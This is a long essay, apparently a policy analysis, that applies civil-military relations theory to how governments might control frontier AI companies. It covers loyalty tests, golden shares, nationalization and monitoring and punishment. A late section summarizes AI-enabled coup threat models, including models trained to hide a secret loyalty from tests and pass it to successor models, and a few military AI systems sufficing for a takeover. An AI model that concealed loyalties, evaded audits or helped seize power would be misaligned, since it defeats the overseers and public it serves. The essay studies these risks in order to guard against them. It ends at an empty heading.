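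A favored AI contractor becomes an instrument of subjective control, like a rival military force, when the government picks it for its allegiance. Competition between suppliers can also protect a state, but it requires no loyalty test. According to Quinlivan, a second army does not have to be able to win a civil war, but it needs equipment comparable to the regular army's and enough strength near the capital to stop a coup. A loyal AI company would similarly have to be close to the frontier, and a government might get it there by redirecting chip deliveries and power supplies away from its competitors.

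Overlapping watchers already exist in a loose form. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after, according to press reports, Amazon Web Services told officials about a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review suggests cloud companies may become quasi-regulators of AI. The government's stated aim was security, and nothing in the episode required Anthropic's leaders to support the administration.

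### Party committees and golden shares in China

Chinese technology companies offer the closest real parallel to penetration. The Communist Party requires a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In a private company, the organization's job is to promote party policy and supervise compliance with the law. It does not formally appoint managers, and its influence depends on who belongs to it. At ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, the party secretary was for some years also a vice president and the company's chief editor, which made him a dual-role official in Perlmutter and LeoGrande's sense.

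The state has also bought golden shares, small holdings with special rights. In 2020 an entity tied to China's internet regulator took 1 percent of a key subsidiary of Weibo, a social network, for about 10.7 million yuan. It gained the right to name one of three directors and a veto over some content decisions and some future financing. A similar entity took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in April 2021, also with one of three board seats. In January 2023 another such entity bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary.

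The state made these purchases mainly to control what Chinese users can read and watch, so they are evidence more about media platforms than about AI laboratories. But they show that a government can get a board seat with a 1 percent holding, which would not ordinarily bring one.

The Cairo Review calls the wider Chinese approach "state steering". The state builds computing centers, directs purchases, sets standards and requires companies to register their models, so it has little need to seize a company. Beijing might go further if, for example, an indispensable lab resisted its guidance or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, the Review expects tighter licensing and deeper party involvement to come before formal expropriation.

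### Commissions and equity stakes in the United States

On June 13, 2025, the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, was to spend roughly 120 hours a year advising the Army on adopting new technology.

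The Army wanted the executives' expertise and gained no authority over their companies. Critics worried more that the companies would influence the Army, because some of them sell to the military. A commission could still create sympathy between a company and the armed forces over time. But it does not bind an executive to the administration, because officers swear their oath to the Constitution. Unlike the enlisted oath, the officer's oath does not mention obeying orders, according to course material from the National Defense University.

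Former officials have also moved into AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. OpenAI chose him, so his seat gave the government no formal power. The Cairo Review lists the appointment among the moves that lead Chinese observers to see American AI as a state weapons project.

The US government's equity stakes in companies vary widely in how much control they bring. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion that it had already awarded the company in grants. It received no board seat or special information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government said the stake was meant to support domestic chipmaking and earn a return for taxpayers. Two weeks earlier, Donald Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his ties to China,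 and he dropped the demand after they met. That pressure over who led the company was closer to subjective control than the shareholding was.

The government's golden share in US Steel, created in June 2025, has much stronger terms. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, the president gained the right to name a director and to veto moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad or closing plants. The aim was to protect jobs and steel production. A similar share in an AI company might let a president veto the release of a model or the appointment of a head of security. Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies in early June 2026. Terms like Intel's would mostly give the public a share of the profits, while terms like US Steel's would give whoever was president a say in how the company was run.

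### Partial and full nationalization

Few people propose that the US government buy or seize an AI company outright. Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to join a government project more or less voluntarily, under arrangements like those between the Pentagon and its main contractors. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning. In both cases the main concern is national security.

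The Cairo Review argues that a gradual process is more likely and has already begun. At first, companies report on their models and let the government test them. The government then gains a say over some training runs and releases, and later builds classified versions and secures priority access to computing power. Formal nationalization would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis broke out. The June 2026 executive order belongs near the start of this sequence. It set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine models up to 30 days before release and rejected licensing.

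Most of these steps would change a company's conduct but not its allegiance, so they could equally fit objective control. They would become subjective control if, for instance, security clearances or access to chips came to depend on an executive's politics. Government ownership could also fit either model. A nationalized lab could have a neutral civil service staff or a chief whom each new president replaces.

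The government has taken over large private companies before. To rescue the housing market in September 2008, it seized control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which finance American mortgages, and replaced both chief executives. An AI company with huge commitments to pay for computing power might also need a rescue, and a government that provided the money could ask for board seats in return.

### What loyalty might cost

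Quinlivan found that coup-proofing made the three countries safer for their rulers and weaker in war. Some units of the second army could be very good, because they had the best weapons and longer-serving soldiers. But the rulers kept key capabilities and reserves in these forces, where they might not be available when the regular army needed them. Syria sent new T-72 tanks first to forces around Damascus and passed older tanks on to units facing the enemy. A government that gave its best chips to a loyal but mediocre AI company would similarly weaken its own capabilities.

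In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, expects the harm to be worse in AI. A lab depends on a small number of researchers who are often already rich and can change employers easily, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a lab to train a version of its model without certain refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four essential people leave. Investors begin to worry about political interference, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the lab's debts in exchange for board seats and more classified work, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

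This thought experiment assumes that the lab's leaders and staff resent the government from the start. Advocates of loyal leadership could answer that it supports their case, since the government would not need to force a company whose leaders shared its aims. But the staff would also have to share those aims, and a new chief executive does not bring a new staff. The threat of resignation will weaken as models take over more of the research, because a few departures will slow a lab less. That would make political control easier, including for a government that wanted to misuse the company.

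### Loyalty to the constitution or to incumbents

The main objection to subjective control is that it secures loyalty to the government and not to the constitution. The Bulwark's *America's Generals Shouldn't Face Political Loyalty Tests* argues that armies stay out of politics when politicians don't politicize them. Executives who owe their jobs to one party pose the same danger, because they have reason to fear the other party's victory and would control tools that could help prevent it.

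Shared wrongdoing would make the problem worse. Quinlivan writes that members of Iraq's security services had taken part in so many of the regime's crimes that they could not hope to change sides after a coup. If an AI company had helped an administration spy illegally on its opponents, the company's leaders would have a personal interest in the outcome of the next election.

Favored forces can also develop their own ambitions. Asad gave command of Syria's main protective force to his brother Rifaat. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, Rifaat seemed ready to succeed him, and in early 1984 his troops spent weeks facing units loyal to Asad in Damascus before he backed down. A favored AI company could become the most dangerous, because the government would have given it the most power and the least scrutiny.

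Supporters of subjective control can reply that loyalty need not stay partisan. *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations* argues that control of the Soviet army began as subjective control in Huntington's sense but came to resemble objective control as officers absorbed the regime's values. However, the Soviet Union had a single ruling party, so its officers could absorb the values of both party and state without the choice between them that officers in a democracy would face at the first change of government.

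African cases give the reply more support. When Tanzania allowed other parties in 1992, it abolished the ruling party's structures in the army and barred soldiers from joining any party. According to Lindemann, the ruling party kept considerable informal influence, and because it has never lost power nationally, nobody knows whether the army would serve another party. In Zambia, where Lindemann finds the same broad strategies, voters removed the ruling party in 1991 and the army accepted the result. An army with ties to a ruling party can therefore accept that party's defeat, at least where recruitment has been broad and the outgoing leader is willing to leave.

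A legislature could also prevent any one party from controlling the government's presence by requiring confirmation of government directors, giving them fixed terms and reserving some seats for the opposition. These rules would address much of the objection, but they would do so by removing the partisan loyalty that defines subjective control. The result would be public oversight from inside the company, which is compatible with neutrality.

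The strongest reply is that voters can remove even a partisan government, but not a chief executive. If one of them must control a decisive technology, the government looks safer, but only as long as voters really can remove it. A head of state might be able to use a loyal AI company to usurp power by spying on opponents, flooding a campaign with persuasive messages, or doing without the officials who would otherwise refuse an unlawful order.

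## The case for monitoring and punishment instead of trust

Objective and subjective control both try to make the people who hold power want to obey. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver instead assumes that soldiers often want something other than what civilians ask of them, and argues that their obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehavior. Feaver wrote about the American armed forces, so applying his theory to AI companies is an interpretation. A state that did so would focus less on what executives believe than on what they could hide and what would happen to them if they were caught.

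### What professionalism leaves unexplained

In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) criticized both Huntington and the sociologist Morris Janowitz, whose *The Professional Soldier* (1960) argued that officers obey because they share the values of the society around them. Feaver objected that both men explain obedience by the kind of person an officer has become. This explanation gives a government little help when a general deliberately delays carrying out an order.

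Huntington also predicted that a liberal United States could not sustain the forces it needed for the Cold War unless its society became more conservative. The Classics of Strategy essay recounts Feaver's reply that the country prevailed while becoming more individualistic. Civilians habitually intruded into military affairs instead of granting the autonomy that was supposed to secure obedience, and the officer corps became more politicized. This damages Huntington's account of American history, but it cannot show that norms played no part, because officers who kept obeying while civilians meddled may have had unusually strong norms.

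*Agency Theory*, an article that applies Feaver's ideas to African armies, suggests a way to defend Huntington against the charge that he defined professionals as people who obey. On this reading, officers submit because civilians give them autonomy in return. But autonomy is then a reward for obedience, which brings Huntington's theory close to Feaver's.

### Working and shirking

Feaver took his framework from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent that has different aims and knows more about the work. In Feaver's terms, an agent works when it does what the principal wants and shirks when it does what it prefers instead, however hard it labors. An army that fought energetically in a war its government wanted to avoid would therefore be shirking. Feaver also counts officers as shirking if they follow every order but undermine civilian authority in the long run.

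Much shirking happens before anyone gives an order. *Agency Theory* compares officers with a car mechanic, who knows what the car needs and earns more by recommending the expensive repair. Officers who dislike a mission can likewise exaggerate what it would cost. An AI company could tell a ministry that a safeguard is technically impossible when it is only expensive, or overstate a foreign rival's progress to win a contract.

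*Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (Sulmasy and Yoo, 2007) collects American examples of military leaders putting pressure on civilian leaders without refusing an order. When Bill Clinton moved to end the ban on openly gay service members, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected. The military lobbied Congress to write the ban into law, and warnings of mass resignations leaked to the press. Clinton settled for the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" policy. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly opposed intervention in Bosnia while politicians were still debating it.

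Feaver holds that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong", and he would rather see officers carry out a foolish policy than cleverly evade it. But it is not always clear which civilians hold that right. Sulmasy and Yoo also describe military lawyers who opposed George W. Bush's special courts for terrorism suspects and preferred ordinary courts-martial. The administration saw this as resistance to civilian control. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the special courts violated a provision of the Geneva Conventions that, it concluded, Congress had incorporated into military law. The lawyers' position was therefore closer to what Congress had enacted than the president's was. Likewise, an AI company that refuses an official's unlawful request is not shirking if its principal is the state as a whole rather than that official.

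### How closely to watch

*Agency Theory* lists several ways civilians can monitor an agent, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive. Each has a plausible counterpart for AI companies.

| Method | In the armed forces | Possible counterpart for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on delegation | Civilians write the rules of engagement | The state decides which uses or releases need its approval |
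| Incentives | Lighter oversight in return for compliance | Fewer reports from companies with a good record |
| Screening | Standards for entry | Background checks on people who can copy a model's weights |
| "Fire alarms" | Journalists, think tanks and rival services | Whistleblowers, journalists and competitors |
| "Police patrols" | Audits, required reports and hearings | Inspections, incident reports and embedded evaluators |
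| Revoked authority | Another agency takes over the task | Another supplier takes over the work |

Civilians monitor the military less closely when monitoring is more burdensome. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarizes how Feaver used this idea and officers' expectations of punishment to explain two periods of American history. During the Cold War, civilians and officers disagreed widely, but intrusive monitoring was not very burdensome, and officers expected punishment because they had seen Harry Truman, an unpopular president, fire Douglas MacArthur, a popular war hero. In the 1990s, civilians still monitored intrusively, but officers shirked. The two sides disagreed even more than before, a 1986 law had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs more powerful, and Clinton's uneasy relationship with the military made punishment unlikely.

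If Feaver is right about the 1990s, inspecting AI companies more thoroughly will achieve little unless the companies expect consequences for what inspectors find. But the evidence for his account is weaker than it looks. Owens writes that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years, which is hard to reconcile with Feaver's claim that monitoring was intrusive. Nobody measured how much punishment officers expected, and inferring it from their behavior risks the same circularity that troubled Huntington's theory.

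Closer monitoring can also change how the people being watched resist. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) argues that as new technology lets presidents see more, officers who feel they are losing autonomy will bargain tacitly over how many resources the president commits to a crisis. A closely watched AI company might similarly turn from hiding things to bargaining, for instance over how many of its best engineers work on government projects.

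### Shared values and hard questions

Janowitz thought that the line between war and peace was blurring and that armies were becoming "constabulary forces", whose role was closer to policing than to all-out war. Officers would therefore need to be politically aware and to absorb many of their society's values. Some writers call this subjective control, but Janowitz's officers would take on the outlook of the whole society, not of one party.

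Some historical evidence supports Janowitz. Huntington argued that isolation after the Civil War made American army officers professional. But according to the Classics of Strategy essay, John Gates found in army reports that, between 1867 and 1897, 17 to 44 percent of officers on duty in established commands served in the settled East. American officers therefore seem to have become professional while mixing with civilians. AI researchers already live among civilians, but they are not a cross-section of society. A company that recruited more widely might notice sooner when its aims had drifted from the public's. Even if companies shared the public's values, though, a regulator would still need some other way to decide which company to inspect.

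Eliot Cohen, a scholar of military affairs, put more weight on what politicians do. In *Supreme Command* (2002) he studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, wartime leaders who questioned their commanders about matters Huntington would have left to officers. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue". According to Ashbrook's *It is Always Right to Probe*, both sides spoke bluntly and the leaders promoted men who disagreed with them, but everyone knew the leaders had the final word.

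Cohen gave PBS NewsHour an example from January 1941, when Britain expected a German invasion. Churchill received a report of an exercise in which the invaders had done very well. He asked how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the Germans, what losses they had assumed and where the fuel came from. The assumptions mattered because the cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home. A minister deciding whether hospitals should use an AI model could question a safety test in the same way, by asking how many attempts the testers made and whether the model could tell that it was in a test.

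Experts may also disagree among themselves. The Royal Air Force could not agree on whether to use chaff to deceive German radar. The bomber force wanted it to reduce losses over Germany, while the officers defending Britain feared that the Germans would copy it. Churchill had to choose, because the question had no purely technical answer. Staff at an AI company could similarly disagree over whether to release a model that finds flaws in software, since it would help both defenders and attackers. A regulator who heard only the company's agreed position would not learn of the disagreement.

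Cohen's evidence has an obvious weakness, since he picked four remarkable leaders who won. Blankshain (2020) concludes in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* that Cohen's cases show civilian intervention can help, but not that autonomy always hurts. Reason's *Command Performances* asks how far the lessons apply to the mediocre leaders who usually govern. Cohen answered on PBS that an average politician can still ask basic questions persistently, as Lincoln did with only about a month of military service.

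Monitoring also depends on politicians being willing to ask questions. *Principals with Agency* (Friend and Weiner, 2022) examined disputes over special operations, cyber operations and nuclear strategy, and found that civilians' deference to the military does not depend only on who has the information. Giving ministers more access to an AI company may therefore not be enough to make them challenge it.

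Questioning can go wrong if it feels like punishment. According to Risa Brooks's analysis, which Blankshain reports, civilian leaders planning for the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used heavy oversight to push through disputed policies, and so cut short the discussion they needed. A state that wants candor from AI companies has to punish concealment and disobedience but not unwelcome advice, and the people giving the advice have to believe that it will make this distinction.

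### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how punishment, norms and loyalty compare. The numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real company. Suppose a company would gain G by defying the state, and the state would catch it with probability p. If the state catches it, the company loses the gain and pays a penalty C. On average, defiance pays if

(1 − p)G − pC > 0, or equivalently p < G / (G + C).

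If a company gains 10 from a minor violation, such as skipping a required safety test, and the penalty is 90, the threshold for deterrence is 10/100, so the state has to catch about one violation in ten. If the gain is 1,000, perhaps because the company could escape regulation for good, and the penalty is still 90, the threshold rises to 1,000/1,090, and the state has to catch about 92 percent of attempts.

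The state may also catch a company and then fail to punish it. If the state imposes the penalty for only a quarter of the violations it discovers, the company still loses its gain whenever it is caught, but the average penalty falls from 90 to 22.5. The threshold for the minor violation is then 10/32.5, or about 0.31.

| Gain from defiance | Penalty | How often the state imposes it after catching the company | Chance of detection at which defiance stops paying |
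|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | Always | 0.10 |
| 10 | 90 | A quarter of the time | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 90 | Always | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 90 | A quarter of the time | 0.98 |

A professional norm adds an internal penalty, N, which is the guilt or lost self-respect executives feel even if nobody finds out. Suppose the state always punishes the violations it detects but detects only 5 percent of them. Skipping the test then has an average payoff of 9.5 − 4.5, or 5, so N must exceed 5 to prevent it. If the gain is 1,000, N must exceed 945.5. Guilt strong enough to keep an engineer from skipping a test may therefore be far too weak when the gain is a hundred times larger. But N can be larger for worse violations. Many people who would skip a test would feel much worse about helping to overthrow a government, and some would refuse no matter how much they stood to gain.

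Loyalty shrinks G, because leaders who want what the government wants gain little by defying it. At the same 5 percent detection rate, defiance is no longer worthwhile once G falls below about 4.7. Loyalty would have to cut a G of 10 by a little over half, and a G of 1,000 by more than 99 percent. A change of government could also push G above its original level.

### What the calculation leaves out

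In Feaver's own model, p varies. Civilians decide how intrusively to monitor based on the burden of monitoring and what they expect the military to do, and the military acts on what it expects civilians to notice and punish. Both sides' expectations depend partly on how much their preferences overlap and on their political strength. An AI company could similarly lower p by hiding evidence, or lobby to lower C.

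Feaver also assumes that officers value several things, including honor, particular policy outcomes and autonomy. Honor corresponds to N. Autonomy is not part of the calculation, but civilians can offer it as a reward by promising lighter monitoring to an agent that behaves well. A company that faces the harshest inspections however it behaves has less reason to cooperate.

The calculation, like Feaver's model, has only one principal. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly 2024) tests the common belief that an agent gains freedom when Congress and the president disagree, because it can play them against each other. In the years after 2013, Congress blocked the Air Force from retiring its A-10 attack aircraft, although the Obama administration supported the plan. The Air Force also failed to prevent the creation of a separate Space Force, even though Congress had shared its doubts for two years.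 Harnly also found an instance in which the Air Force preferred less autonomy. Three cases from one service are weak evidence about companies, but an AI company might also welcome a firm order, for example if it bound competitors too.

An agent can also fail to follow instructions without meaning to. *Principled Agents* (2017) argues that each American service interprets ambiguous policy through its own culture. Two AI companies facing the same penalties might read a vague instruction differently while both believing they were complying, and larger penalties would not fix that.

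Monitoring and norms can also reinforce each other. Blankshain quotes the political scientist Lindsay Cohn, who expects control to be strongest when capable civilians with sound institutions monitor and punish an agent that has a culture of subordination and mostly shares their preferences. In the calculation, a moderate N and a smaller G both reduce the detection rate the state needs, which matters because an inspectorate is unlikely to catch 92 percent of violations.

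### Punishing a company the state needs

A threat deters only if the company believes the state will carry it out. If ministries and armed forces run on one company's models, cutting the company off would punish them too. The company knows this, and punishment becomes less likely as the state grows more dependent. If the state goes from punishing every time to punishing a quarter of the time, it would have to raise the penalty from 90 to 360 to deter as well as before. But no penalty can do more than bankrupt the company, and a dependent state needs to avoid that bankruptcy.

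Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compared MacArthur, whom Truman fired for insubordination, with Powell, who helped defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They concluded that civilians punish when the issue matters enough to them and when they have the military's support. They derived the theory from these two cases, so the cases do not test it. Still, the second condition suggests that a government could discipline one AI company more easily if other companies, or enough of its own engineers, were willing to keep essential services running.

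Many of the punishments Feaver lists do not stop the army from working. Civilians can cut budgets, withdraw privileges, force officers out, make them retire at a lower rank or prosecute them under military law. They can also monitor more intrusively, which officers dislike and which costs the state comparatively little. The state could similarly punish an AI company with extra inspectors, lost privileges and penalties for individual executives. It could also replace a chief executive and keep the company running, as the US government did at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but Altman's quick return to OpenAI suggests that AI executives may be harder to replace.

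A state can also reduce its dependence on a developer before any dispute begins. It could keep a second supplier in regular use, or secure a legal right to go on running a model while it punishes the developer. These precautions look wasteful when there is no dispute, since the second supplier may be worse and more expensive, but they make the threat of punishment believable. Punishing once, even though doing so hurts the state, can also make later threats believable for a long time, as MacArthur's dismissal did according to Feaver.

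### When success removes the punisher

Punishment works only if the state survives to impose it. Feaver accepted this limit and wrote mainly about day-to-day control in established democracies, where soldiers already see themselves as civilians' agents. He called a coup "the ultimate in shirking", because the old agent becomes the new principal. He also wrote that the power to punish depends on the military's willingness to accept punishment. In extreme cases, then, his theory relies on a norm much like the one he found insufficient in Huntington's.

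*Agency Theory* replies that outsiders can punish when a government cannot. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. But the African Union's sanction against Mauritania did not reverse the country's 2005 coup. A foreign government or a supplier of computing power might be able to punish an AI company that could not do without it.

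The worked example shows why an insider power grab is hard to deter. Suppose the state is certain to notice the attempt, but the company has an even chance of succeeding before anyone can stop it. With a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 90, the average payoff is 500 − 45 = 455, so the company can expect to gain from the attempt even though detection is certain. Here p has to mean the chance that the state stops the company in time. Inspections after the fact do not raise that chance, but limits on delegation might, such as a rule that no single executive can start a large training run or direct the company's most capable models in secret.

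McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, model the decision to attempt a coup directly, and their model gives some grounds for comfort. A general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. He attempts a coup only if

E × (S − b) > c,

where S is the chance that the coup succeeds, E is the chance that his forces then defeat the outside threat, b is his share of the benefits if he stays loyal (personal rule counts as 1), and c is the cost of trying. With the illustrative values S = 0.8, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, he attempts it when E is 0.8, because 0.32 exceeds 0.1. If a stronger enemy cuts E to 0.2, the left side falls to 0.08 and he stays loyal.

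A company that seized power would likewise face the state's foreign rivals, which makes an attempt less attractive. This deterrent weakens if the company's AI systems could also defeat those rivals. McMahon and Slantchev find that the risk of a coup arises when the general knows more than the ruler about the foreign threat. A ruler who overestimates the enemy gives the general large forces, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, has little to fear after a coup. Governments that rely on AI companies to tell them how advanced foreign models are face the same risk, and could reduce it by making their own estimates.

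## The case that the military model does not fit AI companies

Huntington and Feaver wrote about the military, which the state creates, pays and commands. A frontier AI company is a private business, and the state is only one of its customers, so lessons about officers may not apply to it. AI might also replace soldiers and officials, which would leave fewer people whose obedience mattered.

### What changes when the organization is a business

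An army's weapons belong to the state, and only the state commands it. AI companies own their models, answer to shareholders, compete with one another and serve foreign customers. Their leaders do not swear an oath, and an American president cannot dismiss them. But defense contractors and banks differ from an army in most of these ways too, and states control them.

| Difference from an army | Defense contractors | Banks |
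|---|---|---|
| Owns its means | Own their factories, but the state owns the weapons it buys | Own their assets, but need a license to operate |
| Answers to shareholders | The same, though government contracts supply much of the profit | The same, though the law limits the risks they may take |
| Competes | Often few rivals for a large weapon | Many rivals |
| Serves foreign customers | Need government approval to export weapons | Must obey sanctions |
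| Leaders swear no oath | The same, though secret work requires security clearances | The same, though regulators can bar people from the industry |
| President cannot dismiss its chief | The same, though the state can withdraw the chief's clearance | The same, though regulators can remove executives for serious misconduct |

States control these businesses through licenses, contracts, inspections and penalties, an approach closer to Feaver's theory than to either of Huntington's models. The profit motive makes punishment simpler, because a fine or a lost contract directly hurts the company's owners.

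AI companies have shareholders, which again raises the question of democratic legitimacy, as it does at any bank. Open Forum's *Gods and demons* accepts for now the Pentagon's position that the state may decide how to use what a company makes, so long as civilians oversee the agency that uses it. But the essay doubts that this arrangement will hold once AI is part of all security and civil life.

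Ownership matters more for AI than for most weapons. An air force owns a jet after delivery, even if it still needs the manufacturer for parts, but the Pentagon buys access to models that private companies continue to train, test and change. According to an opinion piece in *Fortune* (2026), this gives a few unaccountable firms an effective veto over military uses of AI. A government can respond by becoming a part owner. On October 6, 2026, Donald Trump said that taxpayers would receive 40 percent of a new shipyard belonging to a subsidiary of Anduril, a defense startup. But Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, found no published terms, so the stake may not give the government any say in what the company does.

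A state can replace an AI company with a competitor, an option it lacks with its army. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), it presented the number of suppliers as protection against dependence on any one of them. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic. But in late October, eight months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Both accounts may be right, since the new suppliers may not do the work as well.

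All three models of civilian control have a gap when a government relies on a foreign company's AI. Huntington and Feaver assume that the government has legal authority over the force it wants to control. A government that relies on a foreign company cannot choose or dismiss the company's leaders, and it may be able to punish the company only by no longer buying from it, so its position is more like depending on an ally's troops than controlling an army.

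A president cannot dismiss a company's chief executive, and this is partly a safeguard. According to jhallard, the Pentagon threatened during its dispute with Anthropic to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make the company change its terms of service. A president who could dismiss the company's leaders would not have needed the threat, and could have used the same power for partisan ends.

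### Coercion without an army

The law professor Rosa Brooks (2025) argues in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that scholars study civilian control so closely because they assume only the military can overpower a democracy. That was nearly true when the framers wrote the American Constitution. She thinks networked computers have since given governments, companies and even individuals ways to coerce a society without soldiers. In 2021, for example, one group of hackers shut down plants that produce a fifth of American meat, and an attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages across much of the eastern United States.

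Her example of a business owner with this kind of power is Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite internet network. Musk declined to provide service in Crimea for a planned Ukrainian attack on a Russian-controlled target. The American military also relies on Starlink, including for Army command and control. Vladimir Putin reportedly asked Musk not to extend service over Taiwan, as a favor to China. A Ukrainian officer who withheld communications from an attack would have faced punishment, but Musk was not in Ukraine's chain of command.

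Rosa Brooks's other main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created in January 2025 and put under Musk. Musk brought in a small team of computer experts from outside government, who quickly took control of payroll, personnel and data systems at federal agencies. Within weeks, with help from AI tools, they had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or canceled billions of dollars in spending. Senior officials lost access to their buildings and computers overnight. Many of the people and agencies that had resisted Trump in his first term now complied.

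Musk could refuse Ukraine's request because he controlled Starlink, while DOGE had power because the president gave it access. DOGE is therefore better evidence of what an elected leader can do by controlling computer systems than of what companies can do to a government. Losing a job or a grant is also less coercive than facing a rifle, and people can challenge the loss in court.

The case fits her warning that civilian control of the military does not guarantee democracy. In his first two months back in office, Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several other senior officers and replaced them with people he considered more loyal. The armed forces obeyed, so in a narrow sense civilian control was as strong as ever.

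Private contractors can weaken accountability too. Since 2001 the United States has hired companies to guard bases and convoys, staff detention facilities and maintain weapons. Rosa Brooks argues that this mixing of military and civilian roles often lets the executive branch avoid checks by Congress and the courts. A president could use an AI company in the same way, and the company might cooperate willingly.

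If she is right, the comparison with armies fails because armies are no longer special. That is a reason to ask Huntington's question about more organizations, even though his answers may suit them badly because some, like Starlink, have no officer corps to professionalize.

### Coups that need few people

Seizing a state has so far required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out decisions, and workers have to keep the economy running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two co-authors at Forethought, a research organization that studies AI strategy, argues that needing this cooperation spreads power through a society, and that advanced AI could remove the need for it. A later Forethought article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused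 orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse.

The 2025 report describes three ways AI could remove this check:

- A leader could replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone.
- Someone at an AI company could train models to have a hidden loyalty, which the models would conceal in tests and pass on when they helped to build their successors.
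- A few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack military systems or design weapons.

The plotters could succeed without controlling the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers believe that other soldiers already accept the new rulers. He thinks 10 percent of military AI systems might be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

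This is a forecast about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. Armies still rely on human soldiers, so a robot army that obeys one person remains hypothetical. Exclusive access is a more immediate concern. Anthropic had good security reasons for limiting the release of Mythos, but similar reasons could justify a much more dangerous monopoly.

### The state as possible usurper

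Forethought names heads of state and military officials as possible usurpers alongside company leaders. Davidson sees advantages for both governments and companies. A company has the best models by default, but if it made them loyal to its leaders, it would have to hide this from employees, customers and auditors. A new test on a stored copy might reveal the loyalty years later. The loyalty would also have to carry over into hundreds of specialized systems that control particular weapons.

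A head of state can act in the open. A president could claim, as commander in chief, that military robots should follow presidential orders, and current law might allow it. Opponents would then have to defeat the claim politically, because there would be no secret to uncover.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might take two uncertain steps, each with a 40 percent chance, which gives 16 percent. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a company and a government each offer a route to a coup. The estimate is too rough to guide policy, but Davidson treats the government as a source of danger and not only as a protector.

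Every model of control that relies on the state is vulnerable to a president who uses AI to stage a coup. Under subjective control, such a president would have loyal people in the company and, through them, perhaps loyal AI models. Under objective control, an AI model that served every government neutrally would also serve one that was dismantling democracy, unless it refused unlawful orders. Monitoring would not help much either if the inspectors answered to the president.

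Forethought advises against merging frontier development into a single government project unless other risks make it necessary. Outsiders would struggle to audit such a project, because nobody else would have comparable models. The project would also have no competitors to push it to share its best systems. If those systems had a hidden loyalty or a security flaw, the government and the armed forces would have no alternative supplier. Nationalization could therefore move the danger from a company to whoever ran the project.

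Davidson concedes that a carefully designed central project could be safer than the present lack of rules, but he prefers several regulated companies. He suggests, for example, that one company's system could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. But there may not always be several suppliers. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of frontier developers, and the first company to automate its own research could pull far ahead of the rest.

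The Fortune piece objects to the private veto, but Forethought counts contract terms among the checks that a president cannot remove alone. Both worries are reasonable, because a company's refusal could block a lawful defense policy or an unlawful order.

Companies may not see the abuses they are supposed to prevent, since government contracts often forbid them to keep data on how agencies use their models. Forethought wants Congress to set the rules, possibly through the defense and intelligence bills it has to pass every year, and wants agencies to keep full logs of their AI use as federal records.

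### Putting the professional ethic into the model

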